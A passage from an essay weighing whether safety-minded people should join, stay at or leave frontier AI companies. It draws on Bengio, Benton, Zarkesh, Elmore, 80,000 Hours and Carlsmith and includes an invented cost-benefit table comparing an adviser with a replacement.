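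He joined anyway, because he could help shape Claude directly and because frontier companies can do things outsiders can't, such as studying the newest models and sharing evidence of danger. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but his decision didn't depend on that, because one employee's work can reduce a risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

Another argument for staying is that a less careful person would take the job. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes safety researchers who feel trapped by this reasoning. If they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Hirschman gives a similar account of why people stay in a harmful organisation.

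### Leaving

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an appeal to AI company staff. He argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of getting the next model ready to ship. Each company claims it must win the race because only it would use the technology morally. Bengio rejects this because he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

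He also concedes "real reasons to continue", especially insiders' far greater access to information and resources. 80,000 Hours and Carlsmith value the same access, so the disagreement is about whether insiders do enough good with it to outweigh their contribution to the race.

Bengio wants his readers to consider working for organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that will respect human safety instructions. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero when he wrote this. That funding makes his advice more practical, because people who leave need somewhere useful to go, but he was also recruiting for his own organisation.

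Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join the evaluator METR. He thinks AI companies could restrain themselves together if they had political support and legal protection, since an agreement to slow down might currently break competition law. But he doubts that political support will come while outsiders can't see what is happening at the frontier. He says a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". So he wants companies to report incidents and near-misses, disclose how fast their models are improving and submit to independent assessment. METR now has staff inside Anthropic, so people who leave an AI company for an evaluator may keep some of their access.

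Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left at about the same time for a different reason. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he accepts that Anthropic's founders and staff are sincere. But he argues that believing Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good gives them an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which they can use to justify compromising on safety.

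Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. He gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its alignment research, embedded evaluators and recent training delay, but still finds its overall effect on the world hard to justify.

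### Never joining

The campaigner Holly Elmore thinks safety-minded people shouldn't work at AI companies. In a forum post, *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) argues that one more such person can't influence a company of a thousand people that has investors to satisfy and a race to win. "The influence goes entirely the other way," she writes. In 2016 she favoured putting safety people into OpenAI, but she now thinks they had lost their influence by the time ChatGPT showed how valuable the product was.

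She mainly argues that these jobs silence people. Some employees have signed confidentiality agreements. Other people keep quiet because they hope to be hired or because they defer to friends at the companies. If she is right, the whole AI safety movement, including people who don't work at the companies, puts less pressure on them than it could.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied on the forum that the same pressure exists wherever people deal with powerful institutions, and that people seeking jobs in AI policy probably feel it more. He also thought that working at an AI company gives people expertise and a better platform. Google DeepMind's paper on safety, for example, got more attention than it would have from an unaffiliated group.

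The July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development is better evidence that employees can speak. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list made on 28 July, counts 1,134 people, of whom 867 gave their names. But the rest, almost a quarter, signed anonymously, and the list can't show how many others were too nervous to sign. The letter also asked governments for help, which is safer than accusing an employer of a particular failure.

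### Whether a replacement would do worse

An employee may excuse harmful work by saying that someone else would do it anyway, and also claim credit by saying that a replacement would be less careful. Both claims can be true only if the replacement would be just as good at building AI but worse at making it safe. That is possible, but employees also have a motive to believe it.

80,000 Hours finds it a weak excuse to say that someone else would do the job anyway. A job offer suggests that the company expects the applicant to do better work than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, the applicant will probably do more harm too. High salaries also suggest that these companies are short of talent, so refusing a job may mean that less work gets done.

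The same reasoning partly supports the claim about careful people, because a company that loses a good safety researcher will probably hire a weaker one. When another forum user asked Elmore what would happen if all the safety-minded staff left, she said almost nothing would change at the companies. That seems too strong, because OpenAI reportedly scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers had raised, and a less worried staff might never have raised them.

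### What insiders know and what they can change

Few people dispute that insiders know more than outsiders, who can't examine models they have never seen. According to Parekh's (2026) summary, Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be safely released, and that some of the internal debate was about whether to train new ones at all.

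But the public benefits only if someone passes the knowledge on, as people familiar with those debates did when they spoke to Axios. An employee who plans to warn the public also needs to be senior enough to see the danger, and has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to justify risking their career.

Influence over decisions is harder to establish. Fortune (2026) described the summer's training pauses as partly a response to employees' concerns, although the companies cited the break-ins. Even if Fortune is right, the pressure came from more than a thousand people, so a single adviser can't infer much from it about their own chances.

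One of Elmore's readers, Jason, suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. A few people may have a lot of influence, but an applicant should hesitate to assume they will be one of them.

80,000 Hours says that colleagues take criticism more seriously from a high performer, and suggests spending almost all working time on doing the job well. A reformer may therefore have to help the company succeed for years before anyone listens. Carlsmith is wary of plans that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would badly hurt its business.

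### Self-deception

Bengio and Zarkesh both accuse themselves of motivated reasoning, which means believing something because it is convenient. Bengio used to tell himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would fix them in time. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's staff have an incentive to think badly of OpenAI, because the more careful their rivals are, the weaker the case for racing them. He began to have doubts while he worked at Anthropic, but didn't see how biased he had been until he left.

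Such confessions are more credible because they are embarrassing to make. But people who have left also have a decision to defend. Zarkesh's views hardened during three months of conversations with people outside Anthropic, many of whom presumably welcomed his doubts, so he may have replaced one set of biases with another.

Nobody can reliably detect when their own standards are shifting, so precautions are more useful than good intentions. 80,000 Hours advises staff to keep friends outside the company and to stay financially and psychologically ready to quit. Jason suggests that they live well below an AI company salary and announce in advance what would make them leave. A public commitment is better than a private one because other people can notice if the employee changes it. Carlsmith similarly published his views before he started and said he would treat losing the freedom to write as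 a strong reason to leave. He acknowledged that owning shares in Anthropic could make him less willing to push for anything that hurt its business.

### Public trust

Carlsmith admits that by joining Anthropic he may lead people to trust it more than they should. He published his reservations partly to prevent this, and agreed with Anthropic that he needed its approval only for writing about his work there. These precautions were unusually careful, but far more people will learn that a respected critic works at Anthropic than will read his long essay about why.

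A good reputation does harm only when it is better than the company deserves. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, legislators are right to trust it more. But they can't easily check whether it is, which is why Benton wants independent assessments.

Leaving can reduce misplaced trust, but only if the person explains why. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon resigned in September, though chief executives added to it by calling for a slowdown. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, had left in February with a much vaguer letter. He wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but outsiders couldn't do much with that because, according to CNN (2026), he didn't say why he was leaving.

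### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a company that will soon decide whether to delay a dangerous model offers a job to a well-known policy adviser. A delay would prevent 1,000 units of harm. Joining would give the adviser a 3 percent chance of causing the delay, an expected benefit of 30 units. But the adviser's reputation would also lead legislators to trust the company too much and put off a useful law, which would do 24 units of harm.

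If the adviser refuses, the company will hire someone less persuasive and less well known. All these numbers are invented.

| | Adviser | Replacement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of securing the delay | 3% | 1% | 2 points |
| Expected harm prevented | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Harm from lending cover | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Net benefit | 6 | 1 | 5 |

On these figures, the adviser should take the job, because it would do 5 units more good than leaving it to the replacement. But if the replacement had a 2 percent chance of securing the delay, the adviser would prevent only 10 more units of harm than the replacement and cause 15 more by providing cover, so taking the job would make things worse by 5 units. Taking the job stops being the better choice once the replacement's chance reaches 1.5 percent, and nobody can estimate an adviser's influence that precisely.

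The harm from giving the company cover matters only to the extent that the adviser would provide more or less of it than the replacement. If legislators found the replacement just as reassuring, the adviser should take the job for even a slight advantage in influence. The case for joining is therefore strongest for someone who is persuasive inside the company but little known outside it. It is weakest for a famous critic with no particular skill at office politics, who may be the person the company most wants to hire.

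The adviser also has to give up other work. If the adviser could prevent 10 units of harm at a government institute, the company job would be the wrong choice even on the original figures.

### Why a policy adviser's case may differ

A technical researcher usually provides less cover. Suppose that cover does 3 units of harm if the researcher takes the job and 2 if the replacement does, with everything else the same. The researcher should then take the job, for a gain of 19 units if the replacement's chance is 1 percent and 9 units if it is 2 percent.

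Researchers have a different problem, because their work can speed up AI development. 80,000 Hours gives the example of training models on human feedback, which made them easier to control but arguably sped up the whole field. If faster progress added 10 units of harm, a researcher whose replacement had a 2 percent chance should refuse the job after all.

A researcher's results can also be useful to people who distrust the company, since a rival or a university can test a published method for detecting deception in a model. A policy adviser's work partly consists of lending the company credibility. Legislators may accept a safety framework or a position on a bill because they respect the person presenting it, and they usually can't see which internal arguments that person lost. 80,000 Hours thinks protecting powerful systems from theft is probably useful at any company, whereas the value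 of communications work depends heavily on how responsible the company is. Policy work includes some of both. 80,000 Hours also warns of a conflict of interest in governance jobs, because staff help companies shape the rules for themselves and their competitors.

Zarkesh gives an example of how hard that conflict may be to notice. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its models predict text, which AI companies normally guard closely. He considers this a real gesture of good faith, because companies could use such figures to agree on a pace of development. But he points out that the figures are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a rule based on them. An adviser at Anthropic could sincerely raise both objections, yet it would be hard for anyone, including the adviser, to tell whether they would have seemed as convincing if the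 rule had favoured Anthropic.

Policy advisers may also have better alternatives outside AI companies than researchers do. A researcher who needs unreleased models can find them in few other places, but governments and think tanks also write AI policy. Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Governments can't match AI companies' pay, so a good adviser may be harder to replace in government than at a company.
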